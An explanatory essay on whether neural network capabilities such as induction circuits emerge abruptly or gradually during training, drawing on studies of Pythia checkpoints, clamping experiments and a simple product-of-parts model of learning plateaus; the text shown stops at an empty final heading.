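# In what sense neural network capabilities are discrete: whether smooth training produces all-or-nothing behaviour

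## What "discrete" can mean for something learned in small steps

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through a long series of small corrections, so one would expect the network's abilities to improve gradually too. On average they do, and a language model's overall error falls smoothly during training. But some abilities show no sign of developing for most of training and then appear within a short stretch. Researchers disagree about what such a change amounts to. It might be a real jump inside the network, a quick but continuous change, an artefact of the test, or the result of chance, which varies between training runs.

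A *capability* here is something a trained network can do on a defined class of inputs, such as adding two ten-digit numbers. It is different from the score on a particular test, because two tests of the same capability can make its development look quite different.

### From weights to a chosen word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The network first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If uᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

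pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

In the textbook's toy example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8% respectively.

A program that writes text must still pick one token. It can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or use greedy decoding, always taking the most probable token. Suppose training raised the score of "the" from 1.19 to 1.21 and left the other scores alone, so that its probability rose from 39.5% to 40.0%. Sampling would produce "the" only slightly more often, but greedy decoding would switch from "all" to "the".

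Training depends on the network's probabilities and not on which token is finally picked. For each token of the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 44% gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01. Gradient descent computes how a slight change in each weight would change the average loss, and moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where w stands for all the weights, ∇L for the slope of the average loss, and η for a small number that sets the step size.

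A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, which lets researchers examine the network as it was then. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints and seeds from Pythia, a public family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. The paper uses five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (roughly the number of weights). Each size has ten versions trained with different seeds, and each version has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten in the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

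An *attention head* is the characteristic component of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. When the network processes a token, each head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point, again by softmax, and draws information from them in proportion to those weights. Jurafsky and Martin mention heads that attend to a verb when the network processes the verb's object. A *circuit* is a group of several heads or other components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

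### A smooth walk to an algorithm

The weights move in small steps, and the probabilities change with them. In *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, a 2023 interview for the podcast The Inside View, the interviewer asked Michaud, then a doctoral student in physics at MIT, what "discrete" could mean when everything in a network is floating-point arithmetic.

Michaud described two pictures of a neural network. In the first, the network approximates a function, and a bigger network does so at finer resolution. In the second, the network is a collection of algorithms, each with its own circuit. Discreteness makes more sense in the second. Michaud's example was the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text and needs several parts to do it. Training may well be a "smooth walk around the parameter space", where each point is one possible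 setting of the weights. But an algorithm with several parts is, roughly, "either present or not", depending on whether the weights together make it work.

Michaud then partly retracted this, saying that the algorithm is "not fundamentally discrete" because one could define how far the current weights are from weights that would implement it, and watch that distance shrink over training. On this account, the effect on the loss is still discrete, with perhaps only a short window in which the algorithm is partly present. The answer states the puzzle clearly and briefly, but it was unprepared and full of "maybe", and it is a conjecture about what experiments would find.

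Michaud could have made this concession more firmly. The operations inside a standard network are continuous, so for any fixed input, the probability of the correct token is a continuous function of the weights. Along a straight line between the weights from before and after a capability appeared, that probability therefore takes every value between the old one and the new one. This means intermediate states always exist in a finite network if the capability is measured by probability. Training may not spend any time in them, however, because gradient descent need not follow the straight line.

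The distance measure also has weaknesses. Researchers can compute it only once they know the final weights, and many different sets of final weights are equivalent, because reordering the units within a layer changes the weights but not the behaviour. A more serious problem is that the distance could shrink for a long time while the network gained no ability at all. The circuit would be in an intermediate state, but the capability would not, because a capability depends on what the network can do. Much of the disagreement about sudden learning arises because some people are describing how the circuit forms and others are describing how the network behaves.

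A capability is *fundamentally discrete* if it has no intermediate state, or if it changes by a true jump in some well-defined limit. The use of a limit comes from physics, where a finite quantity of water boils over a very narrow range of conditions and the jump becomes exact only as the number of molecules approaches infinity. A capability is *effectively discrete* if intermediate states exist but occupy only a small share of training, or appear in only a small share of training runs. In these terms, Michaud's position is that circuits such as the induction circuit are effectively but not fundamentally discrete.

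All training is also discrete in the sense that computers store weights with finite precision and update them one step at a time. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, and a Pythia run has 143,000 updates. This sense does not distinguish sudden capabilities from gradual ones, because it applies equally to a capability that improves steadily throughout training. Even if a capability arrived within a single update, that alone would not make it fundamentally discrete. One could return to the previous checkpoint, take smaller steps, and see whether intermediate states appeared.

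### How short is short

"A small share of training" needs a number. The *transition share* is the time a network takes to go from 10% to 90% of full performance, divided by the total time it takes to reach 90%:

transition share = (t₉₀ − t₁₀) / t₉₀.

A capability that improves at a constant rate from the first step has a share of 0.89. One that improves quickly at first and then ever more slowly, along an exponential curve, has a share of 0.95. If the network instead makes no progress until about step 49,000 and has nearly mastered the task by step 51,000, the share is about 0.04. The definition sets no cutoff, so effective discreteness comes in degrees, and a share of 0.04 is a much stronger case than a share of 0.4.

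The ratio compares the change with the wait before it, so a small value can come from a fast change or a long wait. A transition that lasts 2,000 steps has a ratio of 0.5 if it ends at step 4,000 and 0.02 if it ends at step 100,000. This makes the ratio suitable for judging how likely a random checkpoint is to show the capability half formed, but misleading as a measure of the underlying process's speed.

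On a four-way multiple-choice test, guessing earns 25%, so "10% of full performance" has to mean a tenth of the way from chance to mastery. The time axis also matters, because many published training curves use a logarithmic one, which compresses late training. A capability that grows from step 10,000 to step 100,000 has a share of 0.9, which is nearly as gradual as learning can be. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, the same growth fills only the last fifth of the plot and can look sudden.

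### Time, size and luck

The transition share describes one network over time, but many of the best-known claims about sudden abilities compare networks of increasing size, each tested once at the end of its training. The word "emergent" covers both cases and more. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds that researchers use it for sudden jumps in benchmark accuracy with scale, and also for any ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have, even if the ability develops gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the word more strictly. It defines an emergent ability in terms of a distribution of inputs, a metric, and a sequence of models indexed by some parameter, such as scale or training time, so a claim about emergence with scale is different from a claim about emergence over training time.

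Three axes matter here. The most direct is training time within one run, where a single network changes and each state develops from the previous one.

On a plot of capability against the size of a model or its training data, each point is a separate training run. A network with 160 million parameters did not start as one with 70 million. A "jump" on such a plot is therefore a large difference between neighbouring runs rather than a sudden change within one network.

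The remaining axis is the seed, with size and data fixed. Seeds have no order (seed 7 is not between seeds 6 and 8), so results across seeds don't form a curve that could jump. The counterpart of a jump is a *bimodal* distribution, in which results cluster around two separate values with few cases between them. A seed also can't be followed from one model size to the next, because the initial weights it produces at two different sizes have no meaningful relation to each other, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out.

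A jump on one of these axes does not imply a jump on another. Suppose four networks, ordered from smallest to largest, each acquire a capability abruptly, at steps 250,000, 180,000, 130,000 and 90,000. If all training stops at step 143,000, only the two larger networks have the capability, and a plot of capability against size shows a sharp threshold. Yet size affected only when each network acquired the capability, and that step changed gradually with size. If training had continued to step 300,000, all four networks would have had the capability and the plot would have been flat.

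Conversely, a capability can appear abruptly as network size increases but develop gradually during training. For example, a task might need at least two layers, so that one-layer networks always fail, while two-layer networks improve slowly and steadily until they master it.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a sudden gain with network size can reflect a gradual change in the probability that a training run succeeds. Suppose that probability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, and that each run either succeeds or fails outright. A researcher who trains one network per size, as is usual, could easily see two failures followed by three successes and conclude that there is a threshold at the middle size. The average over a hundred random seeds per size would rise in a nearly straight line.

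Averages can hide jumps as well. Imagine ten runs that each acquire a capability within 1,000 steps, the first starting at step 20,000 and the others following at intervals of 10,000. Each run has a transition share below 0.04, but their average rises steadily over about 90,000 steps and has a share of about 0.8. The variation between runs also depends on when they are compared. At step 65,000, five runs would have the capability and five would not, which is a bimodal result. By step 120,000, all ten would have it.

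### What would count as evidence

Evidence about whether a capability appears abruptly during training has to come from individual runs, and from a quantity that can take intermediate values, such as the loss or the probability of the correct answer. Baherwani and colleagues count a capability as present once the correct token is the most probable one, and they date its arrival to the midpoint between the first checkpoint that meets this condition and the checkpoint before it. This is a sensible way to find out when a capability arrived, but it cannot by itself show how fast it arrived, because a yes-or-no criterion changes at a single point even when the probability of the correct token has been rising for the whole run.

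The spacing of the checkpoints limits what we can conclude. If the probability is near zero at step 60,000 and near one at step 61,000, the transition share is at most about 0.02, which is strong evidence of effective discreteness. If the same rise occurs between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the share could be as high as a third. Neither case is evidence for or against fundamental discreteness, because nothing was recorded between the checkpoints.

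Testing whether a capability appears abruptly with size requires models at many closely spaced sizes, with several seeds at each. Each of the five Pythia sizes is more than twice as large as the one below it, so a capability that is missing at 70 million parameters and present at 160 million could have grown gradually across the sizes in between. Good evidence of an abrupt change would be that the proportion of successful runs goes from almost none to almost all within a band of sizes that is narrow compared with the whole range. The threshold would also have to remain after longer training, since otherwise it may only reflect which networks had enough time to learn the capability.

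Whether a capability is discrete across random seeds depends on how many runs end with it half-formed, and a handful of runs is too few to tell. If one run in five ended that way, a sample of ten would still contain no such run about 11% of the time, while for a sample of 80 the chance would be negligible. Hartigan's dip test provides a formal check by measuring how far the observed results depart from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. The runs must share the same model size, data and number of steps, and the results should still form two clusters when training continues, because a run that looks like a failure may only need more time.

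## A capability that needs several parts at once: the induction circuit

Michaud's example of an algorithm that is "either present or not" was the induction circuit. Its formation is among the most closely studied events in language model training. If "Mrs Dursley" appears once in a text and "Mrs" appears again a few sentences later, the circuit raises the probability that the next word is "Dursley". In general, after A B … A, it makes B more likely to come next, whatever A and B are.

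### Two heads, one prediction

The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Each head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current token, and a list called a key from that token and each earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that token. The head then adds the weighted information from these tokens to the network's representation of the current token, where later layers can use it.

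The *previous-token head*, in an earlier layer, gives almost all its attention weight to the token just before the current one. When the network processes B, this head copies A's identity into B's representation, which then encodes "B, preceded by A". When the network reaches the second A, the query of the *induction head*, in a later layer, matches keys that encode "preceded by A". The induction head therefore gives most of its weight to B and copies B's identity to the output, which raises B's score as the next token.

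In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a small task to show what each part contributes. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two pictures, each followed by its label, and then one of the pictures again, as in A 0 B 1 A. The network must give the matching label, here 0. There are five possible labels, and their pairing with pictures changes at random between sequences, so the network has to find the answer in the sequence itself.

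A network that ignores the sequence is right 20% of the time, and its loss is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Adding only the previous-token head changes neither number. The representation of 0 now records that A came before it, but no later head uses that record. If the network instead has only an induction head that can copy labels, the labels don't record what came before them, so the head's query has nothing to match. The head attends equally to 0 and 1 and copies both. One of them is correct, so accuracy is 50% and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With both heads, the network copies only 0, is right almost every time, and has a loss close to zero.

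The copying part therefore gives *partial credit*, meaning lower loss or better performance from having only some of a circuit's parts. The previous-token part gives none here until a later head can use it. Copying alone gives much less credit in ordinary text than in this task, because an ordinary context holds hundreds of different tokens rather than two labels.

### The abrupt rise in language models

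Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. To find induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head's *prefix-matching score* is the average attention it gives, during the second copy, to the token that came after the current token in the first copy. The tokens are random, so knowledge of English doesn't help the model predict them.

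In models with more than one layer, the scores of some heads rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the models became much better at using context, which Olsson and colleagues measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. One-layer models formed no induction heads and barely improved at using context. This fits the account above, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

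The change is visible in the models' predictions of individual words in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models got better at finishing "The Dursleys", a phrase that repeats. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two changes can happen together without one causing the other, so the researchers altered the architecture to test for causation. They let each attention head mix the preceding token's key into the current token's key, in a proportion learned during training. This supplies the previous-token part without a separate head. One-layer models then did learn to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than before. This is good evidence that, at least in small models, the lack of this part had prevented or delayed the ability. Removing induction heads from trained attention-only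 models also eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. This is weaker evidence about how the ability forms, because a finished network can depend on a component whose arrival did not produce the ability.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They estimated which training samples did most to strengthen the induction heads in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models through the window in which the heads form, with those samples deleted or duplicated. The samples made up at most a tenth of the data. Deleting them delayed or weakened the heads, duplicating them made the heads form sooner, and the models' use of context changed accordingly. Deleting the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

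If the window covers most of the rise, the transition share is about (5 − 2.5)/5 = 0.5, since the change took as long as the wait before it. The rise looks abrupt partly because the largest models trained for so long that the window took up only 1–2% of the run. The researchers also had only 15 snapshots of those models, and they warned that a coincidence in time is weaker evidence with so few points.

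### Which part causes the delay

In ordinary training, the small networks of Singh and colleagues soon learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave them 50% accuracy. They stayed there for a while, and then accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%. To find the cause of this *plateau* (a stretch in which the loss barely changes), the researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed the output of one part of the circuit at its ideal value from the first step of training and let the network learn the rest.

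They divided the circuit into three parts: the previous-token head's work, the induction head's matching of query to key, and the copying of the label to the output. For simplicity, they allowed only one active head in the second layer. When the network had to learn all three parts, the transition took about 200,000 iterations. Giving one first-layer head a perfect previous-token attention pattern hardly changed the loss curve. Supplying the whole previous-token part, which also copies the previous token's information forward, cut the transition to about 75,000 iterations, but a plateau and a drop remained. Supplying only the label copying left a short plateau and then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations.

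The plateau went away only when the network had a single part left to learn. It learned to copy along a smooth exponential curve when matching was supplied, and to match along a nearly smooth curve when copying and the previous-token part were supplied. Neither copying nor matching is hard to learn by itself, so the delay comes from having to learn the parts together, when the benefit of improving one depends on the state of the others.

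The timing of the jump also depended on each part separately. More kinds of picture slowed the learning of matching without affecting copying, more labels slowed copying without affecting matching, and both changes delayed the jump. This is a strong result because it comes from intervening during training. However, the clamp on the previous-token part also separated information that the network normally has to disentangle for itself, so some of the speed-up may come from an easier task.

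Inspecting checkpoints alone would not have revealed this. When Singh and colleagues gave each checkpoint from an ordinary run a perfect matching pattern, the copying part also seemed to form abruptly. It forms abruptly in an ordinary run only because the other parts are forming at the same time.

### Jumps in the Pythia models

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same kind of event in the Pythia models, using four tasks of one prompt each. In the copying task, the model is given a string of tokens and then the same string without its last token, which it must supply. In another, it must finish a word that appeared earlier in the text, adding "tion" to "atten". In the third, it must give the next entry in a numbered list. In the last, indirect object identification, a sentence mentions Mary and John, John gives something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient.

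At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs could do the copying task by the end of training, but some runs at smaller sizes never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. In the runs plotted in detail, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Because probability is a continuous measure, yes-or-no scoring alone doesn't explain the jump.

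The researchers then compared the last checkpoint before the jump with the first one after it to test what had changed. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern, meaning the weights it gave to each token. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one. They left everything else unchanged, including the information that head could copy. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token. They excluded heads that had only shifted weight towards the first token of the prompt, a pattern that is common in trained transformers and hard to interpret.

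Pasting in the attention patterns of the top 16 heads together gave the model most of the ability about a thousand steps before it acquired it by itself. Pasting in smaller sets of heads gave it less. In the copying task, two of the important heads changed from nearly even attention to recognisable previous-token and copying patterns. In the task with John and Mary, one head had already been attending to the wrong name, and most of its attention moved from "John" to "Mary".

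The result implies that most of the circuit was in place before the jump, while the capability still looked absent. The earlier checkpoint could already move the right information to the output once its attention pointed to the right tokens. A few heads gave part of the effect and more heads gave more of it, so a partly assembled circuit can partly work, at least when a researcher assembles it by hand.

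Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning attention patterns is the bottleneck, but the patching experiment alone shows only that the patterns were the last thing missing, not that they were the hardest thing to learn. In a copying task, a pattern taken from a successful network already contains the location of the answer, so it's not surprising that a working copying head does well with it. The researchers also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, which favours a large effect.

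### A task with a known answer

Better support comes from synthetic tasks in which the researchers knew the right attention pattern in advance. In the linear-map task, the network receives a row of 16 random bits and has to output another row of 16. Each output bit indicates whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even. The positions of the three input bits used for each output bit stay fixed throughout training, and the network has to discover them.

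As a one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this, its loss alternated between plateaus and drops, with each drop corresponding to one output bit. In the drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined most closely, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from nearly even attention to jointly selecting the inputs for that bit. Models trained from different seeds learned the bits in different orders.

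The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct input positions. The network learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately. The odd-or-even calculation was therefore easy to learn, and the earlier delay came from learning where to attend. Gopalani and Hu had reported in 2025 that plateaus on other algorithmic tasks last until the right attention pattern forms.

The network could learn any version of the task with 8 input bits, but with 32 it could learn almost none in 10,000 steps, except those where each output depended on a single input or on all of them. A second task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The loss fell smoothly for short rows and more abruptly for longer ones, and at 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention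 bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at any row length.

The rule for updating a cell is equally simple in short and long rows, so the algorithm alone cannot explain the abruptness, which also depends on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a learned but fixed way of mixing positions, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the cellular automata.

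The linear map also shows that whether a capability looks all-or-nothing depends on how broadly we define it. Computing one output bit looks all-or-nothing, but computing the whole map doesn't, because the network passes through many states in which it gets only some of the bits right. How far this carries over to language is uncertain, because the right pattern in these tasks depends only on position, whereas an induction head must find its target by content. Baherwani and colleagues note that content-dependent patterns may behave differently.

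### What the checkpoints leave out

A Pythia training step uses about 2 million tokens, so each 1,000-step gap between late checkpoints covers about 2 billion tokens. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied took about 2.5 billion tokens to form. A change that took the same number of tokens late in a Pythia run would fit into one or two gaps and would look instantaneous.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a new 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps, because the public checkpoints were too sparse between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to show how the induction circuit formed. In the new checkpoints, the scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before a sharp increase in a separate measure of how closely the model's losses on different repeated sequences move together.

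In a transformer with 3 million parameters, Lee and colleagues found that the induction circuit "emerges gradually", with the score peaking at step 9,000 of 15,000. They also trained copies of this model in which tokens that completed a repeated pattern counted four times as much for 500 steps. When they did this very early, the circuit formed late or not at all. When they started at step 4,000 or 5,000, the score rose sharply during those 500 steps. The same extra weighting had opposite effects at different times, so the network must have changed in some relevant way in between, well before the circuit reached full strength.

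Another weakness is that accuracy counts a prediction as a success only if the correct token is the most probable one. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the correct one can climb from last place to second without changing the accuracy. In their example run, accuracy began to improve slightly later than the prefix-matching score and the average rank of the correct token. Plotting the correct token's probability helps only partly, because a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred would be invisible on a plot from 0 to 1, although it lowers the loss on that token by 9.2.

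Aoyama and colleagues could use the batch size and the length of the training texts to predict when induction heads begin to form. Model size made no significant difference, and the timing varied little across three seeds. Yet Pythia models learned the copying task at widely different points in training, with larger models learning it earlier. These findings can both be right if a network has induction heads long before it succeeds on a particular prompt.

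Further results from Baherwani and colleagues point that way. Different prompts for the same copying task succeeded at different steps of the same run. But in the 410-million-parameter models, the most important heads for different prompts overlapped, on average, nearly five times as much as expected by chance. The researchers suggest that one circuit may do the copying while others determine when the network uses it. If so, the ability to copy across the whole class of inputs may develop over much more of training than the jump on any one prompt suggests.

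### Parts with uses and strengths of their own

One objection to the idea of assembly is that the parts are useful before the last one is in place, while assembly suggests that nothing works until then. The 50% plateau in the picture task is an example. Singh and colleagues also found that first-layer heads directly lowered the loss early in training, before the circuit existed.

A single part of a finished network can also serve several purposes. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on equations whose symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next. In their main model, one head did most of the copying when the same equation had appeared before. The head also mattered when only the reversed equation had appeared and the network had to answer "ba" from "ab". More than 97% of the time, it raised the score of whatever token it attended to,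 even when that token was wrong. A general-purpose part like this could form because it helps with one task and later complete a circuit for another.

The parts also vary in strength. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports prefix-matching scores for Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model.

About 3% of the heads that this 2024 study measured score 0.3 or higher, and some reach 0.98. In the Pythia models of Chen and colleagues, induction-head scores at the end of the window ranged from 0.30 to 0.51 across four model sizes. These numbers don't mark the point at which a head becomes an induction head.

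The induction circuit doesn't always have a definite list of parts. The full network studied by Singh and colleagues had eight heads in its second layer, all with some induction-like behaviour. The network reached about 98% accuracy with only the strongest of these heads, and also with only the other seven. Three previous-token heads fed the eight in overlapping combinations. Because so many components in such a network can substitute for one another, no single one completes the circuit.

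A part of the circuit can have a weak effect before it has been learned. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer in which three numbers describe the circuit, one for each part. Under idealised conditions, including weights that start at zero, they proved that copying always develops first, then matching, then previous-token attention. Copying comes first because an average of everything in the context is already a better guess than nothing. Matching can develop before previous-token attention because an untrained first-layer head attends evenly to all the tokens so far, which leaves a faint trace of what came before.

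In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, attention spread evenly over the tokens so far gives the label 0 a mixture that is half A and the label 1 a mixture that is a quarter A. A later head that matches on A will therefore attend more to 0 than to 1, even before any previous-token head has formed. This trace of A gets fainter as the context grows, and Muşat and colleagues proved that the time needed to form the whole circuit grows with the square of the number of pairs. Once matching and copying work, sharpening the trace helps a lot, so the last part, the previous-token head, develops fast.

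Studies of the training data also show that the circuit develops by degrees. Chen and colleagues found that the samples that build induction heads were spread evenly over the period they studied, not clustered around the transition as they had expected. Helpful samples from before or after the transition also worked when the researchers moved them into it. The speed at which the circuit forms can vary too, since Aoyama and colleagues made the rise in head scores less steep by using texts with fewer repeated word pairs.

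This objection succeeds against the claim that the circuit is either present or absent, but it is less effective against the claim that the capability appears abruptly. As a rough calculation, suppose B starts with a probability of 0.1% and the circuit adds b to its score. If b grows at a constant rate from 0 to 10, softmax gives B a probability of 0.7% when b is 2, 5% at 4, 29% at 6, 75% at 8 and 96% at 10. The probability stays low at first and then climbs, but the transition share is still about 0.48. A Pythia run that goes from near zero to near one within a single gap around step 50,000 has a share of at most 0.02. Steady strengthening could not produce that, so the circuit must strengthen much faster near the end than before.

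## Why a product of parts stays near zero and then rises quickly

The late acceleration in the Pythia models also appears in a mathematical model that has only a few numbers and is simple enough to solve exactly.

### Multiplying the parts

Suppose an algorithm has K parts, and let aᵢ be the strength of part i, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). The algorithm needs all of its parts, so let its performance be the product

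p = a₁ · a₂ · … · a_K

and let the loss be ½(1 − p)². Performance is a continuous quantity here, with no pass mark, so the scoring cannot be the source of any suddenness.

Gradient descent with very small steps approximates a continuous motion called gradient flow, in which each weight moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope of the loss. In this model,

daᵢ/dt = (1 − p) × (the product of all the other parts).

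The factor 1 − p is the remaining error, which is close to 1 at the start. The other factor causes the plateau. Improving one part raises p only in proportion to the strength of the others, so while the others are weak, the gradient on every part is tiny. If all the parts start at the same value a, they stay equal, and the equation becomes

da/dt = a^(K−1) · (1 − a^K).

With one part, growth is fastest at the start. With two, the growth rate is at first proportional to a, so growth is exponential. With three, it is at first proportional to a², so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

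The partial credit in this model is very small. If three parts each start at 0.01, their product p is one in a million. Completing one part raises p to one in ten thousand and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4999. Completing a second raises p to only 0.01, and completing the third raises it to 1.

Solving the equation for a starting value of 0.01 gives these times, in arbitrary units:

| Parts (K) | Time to reach p = 0.1 | Further time to reach p = 0.9 | Transition share | Share if the parts start at 0.001 |
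|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 39% | 27% |
| 3 | 98 | 2.0 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |

In the three-part case, da/dt is about a² while a is small, so 1/a falls by about one per unit of time. It starts at 100 and takes about 98 units to reach 2.15, where p is 0.1. At time 50, each part has only doubled to 0.02, and p is eight in a million. At time 90, each part is at 0.1, and p is still only 0.001.

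The rise takes about two units in every row, so extra parts lengthen the wait but don't speed up the rise. The starting value doesn't affect the rise either, because a single number describes the whole state when the parts are equal, so every run follows the same curve from 10% to 90%.

As the starting value shrinks towards zero, the transition share therefore tends to zero for any K of 2 or more, but only because the wait grows without limit. With two parts, the share falls extremely slowly, and the parts would have to start at about 10⁻⁴⁷ for it to reach 2%. In all these cases p still passes through every value between its start and 1, so the capability is at most effectively discrete.

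A three-part product that starts at 0.01 would match a Pythia jump with a share of 0.02. This match is weak evidence because anyone can choose K and the starting value to fit. Checking the model's predictions under different starting conditions is a better test.

### Parts already built, unequal parts and logarithmic time

If one of three parts is complete from the start and stays at 1, the other two follow the two-part equation, and the wait drops from 98 units to 3.5. If two parts are complete, the wait drops to 0.1 and the plateau disappears. This matches the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, in which the plateau disappeared only when a single part was left to learn.

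Unequal starting values also shorten the wait before performance rises. If three parts start at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, their product is still one in a million, but performance reaches 10% after about 34 units instead of 98, and the transition share rises from 2% to nearly 6%. The final rise looks much the same because gradient flow keeps the difference between the squares of any two parts constant, so a gap that is large relative to the parts at the start is negligible by the time they approach 1.

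A very large imbalance between the layers removes the effect. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how layers of similar size amplify each other's growth. When one layer is far larger than the other, it receives almost no gradient and stays nearly fixed, so only the small one learns, and its learning curve has no plateau.

Plotting time on a logarithmic scale can make a plateau appear where there is none. The one-part curve rises fastest at time zero, but on a logarithmic axis that starts at 0.001 it looks flat while time increases well over tenfold, then climbs in an S-shape. The width of the climb still distinguishes the cases. The elapsed time at 90% is 24 times that at 10% with one part, 1.6 times with two, and 1.02 times with three. The transition share is one minus the inverse of this ratio, so a reader can calculate it from a logarithmic plot.

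### Deep linear networks and the staircase

The same equations describe deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Several such layers can compute only what a single matrix could, but they learn differently because the output depends on the product of the matrices.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. If the initial weights line up with these modes, the strength the network has learned for each mode is a product of numbers, one from each weight matrix. These numbers follow gradient descent on a loss proportional to (s − a₁a₂…a_K)², which is the model above with a target of s instead of 1. With two matrices, the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network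 learns strong correlations first.

In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the exact solution approximated linear networks well when they started from small random weights, which do not line up with the modes. It also roughly fitted a network with a nonlinear step between its layers, although they expected this to depend on the task.

When a network learns several modes of different strengths, the single jump becomes a series of jumps. For example, a network might have two matrices, starting values of 0.01, and two modes with strengths 1 and 0.25. By time 5.7, it has learned 90% of the stronger mode but less than 1% of the weaker one, which doesn't reach 10% until about time 11. The loss barely changes between those two times.

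The flat stretches correspond to *saddle points*, settings of the weights where every slope is zero but moving in the right direction would still lower the loss. With two or more parts, the point where all of them are zero is a saddle. Once the network has learned the strong mode, it is near another saddle, because changing the weights for that mode would no longer lower the loss and the weights for the weak mode are still too small to strengthen each other much. Researchers call this kind of training saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), an early analysis, examined in which directions and how fast gradient flow leaves such a point.

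### Attention heads as products of three

An attention head is also a product. Besides its query and key weights, it has value weights, which determine what it takes from the tokens it attends to. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) removed softmax to simplify the mathematics. They trained one layer of the resulting linear attention on sequences of number pairs, x and y. In each sequence, a different linear rule related y to x, and the network had to predict y for a final x.

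Theorists often merge the query and key matrices into one, which leaves a product of two factors. With two factors, the loss stayed flat for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial weight size, then dropped once. Separate queries and keys give three factors, and the researchers reduced each stage of training to an equation in which the value weight v grows at a rate proportional to v² − c·v⁵, for a constant c. The model with three equal parts gives the same form, a² − a⁵.

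The loss now fell in four drops for four-dimensional inputs. At each drop, one head learned one of the main directions along which the inputs vary. The plateaus grew longer as training went on, because the time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance. Both versions can represent the same solution and both reached it, so the same ability can arrive in one jump or in four, depending on how the designer factored the weights.

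Zhang and colleagues also observed the effect of an already built part without clamping anything. In some of their networks, each head had four query-key pairs that shared a single value weight. Once the value weight had grown, it increased the gradients on the head's remaining pairs, which then escaped quickly. The loss had only two conspicuous plateaus, although there were eight directions to learn. When the researchers put softmax back, they again saw one drop with merged matrices and several with separate ones, but they saw this in simulations and did not derive it.

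### How far the theory reaches

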